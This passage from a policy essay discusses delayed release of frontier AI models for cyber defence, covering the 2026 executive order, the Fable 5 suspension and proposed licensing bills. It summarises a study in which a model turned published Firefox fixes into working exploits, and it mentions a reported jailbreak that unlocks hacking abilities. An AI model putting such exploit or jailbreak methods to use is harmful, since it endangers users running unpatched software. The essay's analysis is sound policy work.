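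Not all of this required a restricted release. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and Epoch AI points out that a comparable effort with earlier models might also have found many of the flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked program whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners on it. The model's clearest advantages were that it usually made fewer false reports and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saved engineers time.

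### Repairs can help attackers too

The 10,000 figure counts flaws found, but finding a flaw protects nobody until someone writes a fix and users install it. Fixes to open-source software create a further problem, because developers often publish the corrected code before they send out the update. An attacker can study the correction, identify the flaw and attack people who do not have the update yet.

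In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit published repairs to Firefox, a browser with about 200 million users. The model turned the repairs into working exploits for six recent releases before the updates reached users, using about $1,000 of computing power for each. Repairing more flaws in public therefore creates more chances to attack users, unless updates also go out faster.

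Repairs made in the early weeks of Glasswing were more valuable than the same repairs made in October, because in May no open-weight model could be used to analyze a published fix as cheaply and reliably as GLM-5.3 later could. A company that found its flaws during the head start but left the repairs until autumn lost much of that advantage.

### Who early access helps

Critics of restricted release say it mainly protects the organisations the developer chooses. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes Glasswing as limited to a few major technology companies. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this arrangement, arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have the same tools. Yet Z.ai had also given its own selected partners access two weeks before everyone else. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment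 Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies remain poorly defended.

There is a case for choosing a few large companies, because a few dozen software makers can protect more people than thousands of hospitals working separately. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, for example, every user who installs the update benefits, including those in hospitals. But these companies can't repair a hospital's custom software, replace an old scanner whose maker no longer issues updates, or make anyone install an update. A critic of open releases quoted by The Next Web observes that hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, can't change tactics in a week.

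That argument also counts against waiting for open weights to help everyone else. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, but it has engineers who can do that. An understaffed hospital gains little from a free model, while a ransomware gang can start using it immediately. Paying for security staff would probably help the hospital more than either early access or an open release.

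### Where a few weeks matter

A delay of a few weeks matters most for software whose makers can find a flaw, fix it and update users automatically, such as browsers and cloud services. Palo Alto Networks' three weeks of testing show how much a prepared company can do in that time. Thirty days would be useful to such a company if it had access to the model from the first day and engineers free to make the fixes.

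Power grid operators and hospitals need longer because they may have to replace equipment or find money in next year's budget. Even the four to seven months before an open-weight equivalent appears may be too short. A brief delay could still help if they used it to disconnect vulnerable systems from the internet or test their backups, neither of which requires early access to a model.

Defences against biological attack are even slower to put in place. The US policy on DNA screening takes 340 days to come fully into force, so a 30-day review in November 2026 would have ended more than ten months before the new safeguards were complete. AISI cautions against applying its hacking results to other capabilities. Delaying a dangerous biological model by a month removes a month of risk, which may be worthwhile when one attack could kill many people. But it does little to reduce the risk afterwards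 unless a specific safeguard will be ready when the delay ends.

For everyday uses such as editing an abstract or writing routine code, there is usually no defence to build, so a delay of a few weeks makes lawful users wait without helping anyone prepare.

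## Who sets the length of the delay: discretion, law and abuse

A delay is most useful when it lasts about as long as defenders need, so somebody has to decide how long that is. In the United States in 2026, officials decided this for one AI company at a time, with few published rules. An official who can delay a product for a good reason can also delay one to punish a critic or help a friend, and outsiders may not be able to tell the difference.

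### The executive order of June 2026

In May 2026 the White House cancelled the signing of an executive order on advanced AI hours before the ceremony. David Sacks, its former AI adviser, and other technology leaders had objected by phone, according to Lawfare. The draft gave the government access to new models for 90 days. President Trump signed a version that cut this to 30 days on 2 June. Sacks dropped his opposition because of the shorter period, according to media reports cited in the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The loudest objection was that the draft would slow American developers in their race with China. There seems to have been little public discussion of how long defenders needed.

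The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a voluntary process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to sue if officials took longer than 30 days.

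The 30-day limit covers only the government's head start over the trusted partners, who may get the model well before the public does. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long the partners may have the model to themselves. The order therefore doesn't limit how long the public may have to wait.

The administration justifies the order on defensive grounds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cybersecurity and protection of critical infrastructure among the order's aims. The order creates a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and distribute repairs. It also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.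 Critics of Project Glasswing thought it had left out these defenders. But the Brennan Center notes that the federal cybersecurity agency, which must do much of this work, had lost a third of its staff.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

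The government apparently feared a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that would give unapproved users Fable 5's hacking abilities. The administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an Axios account in which one official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is the argument for an adaptation buffer, and it specifies who needs the time, what they need it for and roughly when the delay would end.

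Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. It said it had seen the technique find a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If that is right, attackers had an easy substitute and the suspension did little to delay them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government's letter contained no details that would let anyone check it.

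The circumstances also made the government's motives hard to judge. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also builds competing models, had raised safety concerns with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. The administration's allies denied that the feud had influenced the June order. None of this proves the order was retaliation, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to test.

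On 26 June the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations, Stratfor reported. Both models returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. The suspension was shorter than the 30 days in the voluntary process, but it interrupted customers who were already using Fable 5, which is more disruptive than making them wait for a launch.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

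OpenAI had planned to open its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June, but it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". Stratfor quotes the company as saying it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", though it considered cooperation the best route to wider access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given a green light. Forlini (2026) reported that the full launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

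OpenAI had no legal duty to wait, but it agreed to do so two weeks after the government forced a competitor's product off the market. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the threat was obvious to every developer. The public record can't show whether OpenAI would have agreed without the government's action against its competitor.

Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August. Three days later they presented it at the White House to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it, but that the administration did not plan to publish it. The public and much of the industry therefore do not know which models it covers or who the trusted partners are. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders cannot tell whether it stops companies from sharing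 models with foreign governments.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that the records' value "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review. The government answered on 30 October that all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, were exempt from disclosure.

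Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the index of those records, which includes a seven-page framework dated 31 July and 28 messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. The messages identify partners "cleared for pre-release access" to a covered model. Officials were therefore approving individual customers, whatever the order says about licensing. The government argues that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that the names come from companies' confidential customer lists. Confidentiality may justify withholding the names, but it is a weak reason to withhold the criteria for choosing the partners.

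The government may also have restricted what it publishes about its tests. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office asks about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. CAISI later published an assessment of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart, so any such instruction did not cover every model.

### A better licensing law, or none

Many critics of the June actions want the government to have the power it used, but under a law. Anthropic itself supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Transformer thinks a licensing regime may be necessary but calls this one the worst version, because the government acted after release and without an agreed threshold. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) describes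 the order as a useful framework but regrets that it is not mandatory. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional vote to overturn the restriction.

Critics object that the requirements for approval are unclear. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) says that nobody, including the officials who grant approval, knows what a company must do to get it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called for "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates" (quoted in Fortune, August 2026). In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, a group of senators asked for a statutory framework and, in the meantime, an unclassified explanation of current policy within 30 days.

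Other critics want no licensing at all. Lyons (2026) wrote *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* before the order, when officials were considering a process like the FDA's. A drug's risks are bounded and measurable because its chemical properties are fixed, but a language model can respond to an almost unlimited range of inputs, and even its developer cannot predict every failure. In Lyons' view, a certificate of safety would falsely reassure people, and its cost would keep start-ups out. Lyons prefers to rely on companies' concern for their reputation, backed by lawsuits when a product causes harm, and cites Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview without a government order as evidence that this can work.

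One company's restraint is limited evidence about what its competitors will do. Lawsuits also come after the harm, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Lyons's argument about certification is stronger, but a short hold while defenders repair their software does not require anyone to certify that a model is safe.

Just Security argues that large developers may like a discretionary process because they have the access to influence it, and that making the process mandatory would lock in their advantage. To avoid this, a licensing law would have to change who writes the rules as well as give them legal force.

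### Legal limits on making people wait

A deadline restrains officials only if missing it has consequences, and an exporter still has no licence if the 90-day deadline passes without a decision. The Export Administration Act of 1979 let exporters petition the Commerce Department over a missed deadline and, if it had not fixed the problem within 30 days, ask a court to order it to comply. Congress repealed that provision in 2018.

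Its replacement, the Export Control Reform Act, requires the government to decide expeditiously and to be open with applicants about the status of their applications. But it also exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies make decisions. The exemption covers the part that lets courts compel an agency to act after an unreasonable delay. Exporters can still bring constitutional claims, but they have no simple way to enforce the deadline. Even where the general law applies, it allows delays that are long by AI standards. A federal appeals court wrote in 2004 that a reasonable time is typically weeks or months, not years, and open-weight models can catch up within months.

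Outside export law, a mandatory review of AI models would need authority from Congress. Just Security argues that courts would quickly stop a permit system with no plausible basis in statute, and the June order cites no specific statute. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, reach a similar conclusion from the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect Congress to clearly authorise decisions of great economic or political importance. They also worry that the usual rulemaking process is too slow to keep up with AI. A voluntary framework avoids both problems as long as companies agree to it.

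The Paperwork Reduction Act makes it hard to create friction through forms alone. An agency usually needs approval from the White House budget office to put the same questions to ten or more people or companies. It must estimate how long the answers will take, which is where figures such as BIS's 29.7 minutes come from. It must also certify that the information has a practical use and that the agency has reduced the burden as far as practicable. An agency could honestly certify a form that identifies a chip's real buyer, but not one whose only purpose was to use up the applicant's time.

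The free-speech objection is that a licence to publish is a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program and a paper about it. The department refused, Bernstein sued, and a district court held that both were speech and that the restriction was unconstitutional, as Lawfare recounts. Mark and Scher stress that the case does not bind other courts and that its reasoning did not cover code that only a machine reads.

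Whether model weights are speech is therefore unsettled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that weights generally express nothing, so a limit on transferring them regulates what they do. Another Lawfare essay replies that language models are built from expression and have a claim to the strongest First Amendment protection. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

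Approval rules might survive a First Amendment challenge even if model weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to decide within a short, fixed period, get a prompt court ruling and carry the burden of proof. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system now, without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. On this reasoning, a 30-day review followed by a judge's ruling would be much easier to defend than a hold that lasts as long as officials choose.

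Someone also has to bring the case, and a developer may hesitate to sue officials who will review its next model, although Anthropic did fight the Pentagon in court. Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, asking who outside the labs could sue.

### Who gets to the front of the queue

When nobody publishes the rules, it helps to know the right person. Some exporters in the CSIS survey hired well-connected lawyers just to learn the status of their applications, which the 2018 law says applicants should be able to find out. Axios describes AI companies having to deal with personalities as much as policy. In June they faced a Commerce secretary who had signed the order against Anthropic, a Treasury secretary who passed along a complaint, and a national cyber director who thought the Treasury was too involved.

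This kind of favouritism hardly shows in the statistics. Suppose 100 applications are waiting and an office decides one a day, in random order. The average wait is 50.5 days. The table shows what happens if some applicants have contacts who can move them to the front.

| Applications moved to the front | Their average wait (days) | Everyone else's average wait (days) | Overall average (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
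| 0 | – | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 55.5 | 50.5 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 75.5 | 50.5 |

If ten of the 100 applicants are favoured, they save an average of 45 days each, while the other 90 wait an average of five days longer, which none of them would notice. The overall average does not change, so an agency could publish it every month without revealing the favouritism. To reveal it, the agency would have to publish waits for different kinds of applicant and note when it took an application out of turn.

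Early access to models creates a similar advantage. The law firm A&O Shearman, cited by Just Security, noted that the June order has no criteria for trusted partners and advised companies to approach the agencies "proactively". A hospital without a Washington lawyer is unlikely to approach them. According to The Next Web, the government previewed the framework to a selected group that largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework's release, partly because secrecy helps the largest laboratories. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) warns that secrecy will also reduce public trust in the government.

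The Center for American Progress imagines a more partisan use, in which officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. The Center offers no evidence that this has happened, but the public could not rule it out under the current secrecy.

### When delay protects a suspect

Officials can also delay action against a company. A business under investigation can keep buying until BIS puts it on the Entity List. The Commerce Department, for example, paused its inquiry into Megaspeed at the Justice Department's request. A pause can be sensible, because a listing warns suspects and may interfere with a criminal case. But an official could also use a pause to protect a well-connected company.

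Delays in listing a suspect get less scrutiny than delays in granting a licence. A licence applicant knows it is waiting and can complain to Congress or the press. When officials hold back a listing, the suspect has no reason to object and the public may never hear of it. Courts rarely intervene, because since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) they have presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule. Deadlines for licences alone would therefore leave officials free to delay listings.

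### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None is law, and any that have been introduced will lapse in January 2027.

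| Proposal | Sponsor or status | Distinctive power or limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

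Deadlines matter most for the MONITOR Act. If a developer needs approval before release, a regulator can delay a model by not answering, so the law has to specify what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. If the regulator instead has a power to block releases, it has to act to stop one, and someone can challenge that decision. The SAFE AI Act has a different timing problem, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start, several times the current lag between closed and open-weight models.

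All three accept danger as a reason to refuse or block a model. Without binding standards, a developer under the FRONTIER Act would have less to measure its model against, and officials would have more discretion. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making delay itself a goal, because the government could require slower growth in capabilities without showing that a particular finished model was dangerous. That would give deliberate delay the statutory basis it lacked in June, and it would give whoever set the pace a great deal of power.

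Developers' ability to appeal would depend heavily on whether the Administrative Procedure Act covered the new regulator. If Congress created no exemption, developers could ask a court to review a refusal or an unreasonable delay, which exporters generally can't do. If Congress copied the exemption in export law, developers would be little better off than Anthropic was on 12 June.

Publication needs a separate provision for a similar reason. The government has withheld the current framework, citing security, confidential business information and privileged internal advice, and a new regulator could cite the same exemptions. Evaluators inside companies would learn more than outside testers, but much of what they learned would also be confidential. A law could require the regulator to publish its criteria, time limits and decisions while keeping test questions and customer names secret.

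### Rules for a deliberate delay

The critics' demands and the gaps in current law suggest several safeguards:

- Officials give the developer written reasons, classified if necessary, that name the danger and the defence that needs more time.
- Each hold ends on a set date unless a court renews it after seeing new evidence.
- The agency takes applications in order and records every exception and every contact with an applicant.
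- It publishes its criteria for trusted partners and the waits of large and small applicants separately.
- Officials who hold back a listing or an enforcement action also record a reason and a date for reviewing it.

These rules would still have let the government act at once on 12 June. Its official had a reason, hardening government systems, and expected to need only a few weeks. A 30-day hold would have covered the 19 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. The main difference is that Anthropic would have had the reasons in writing, and its customers would have had an end date.

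Defenders of discretion can object that such rules remove the flexibility that makes delay useful. Threats do not follow a timetable, and a company could wait for the time limit to expire. If developers knew the exact threshold for a covered model, they could train a model to score just below it. Deadlines can also rush decisions, as the FDA's may have done. The agency can manage some of these problems by keeping its tests secret while publishing its time limits.

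The harder case is a model that officials suspect is dangerous but can't show is dangerous by the deadline. If the developer hosts the model, officials can allow the release, monitor how people use it and suspend it again if they find the evidence. Nobody can recall open weights after release, so a law might reasonably allow a longer hold for them. But the free-speech objection is also strongest for open weights, and holding them indefinitely would do the most to protect closed developers from competition.
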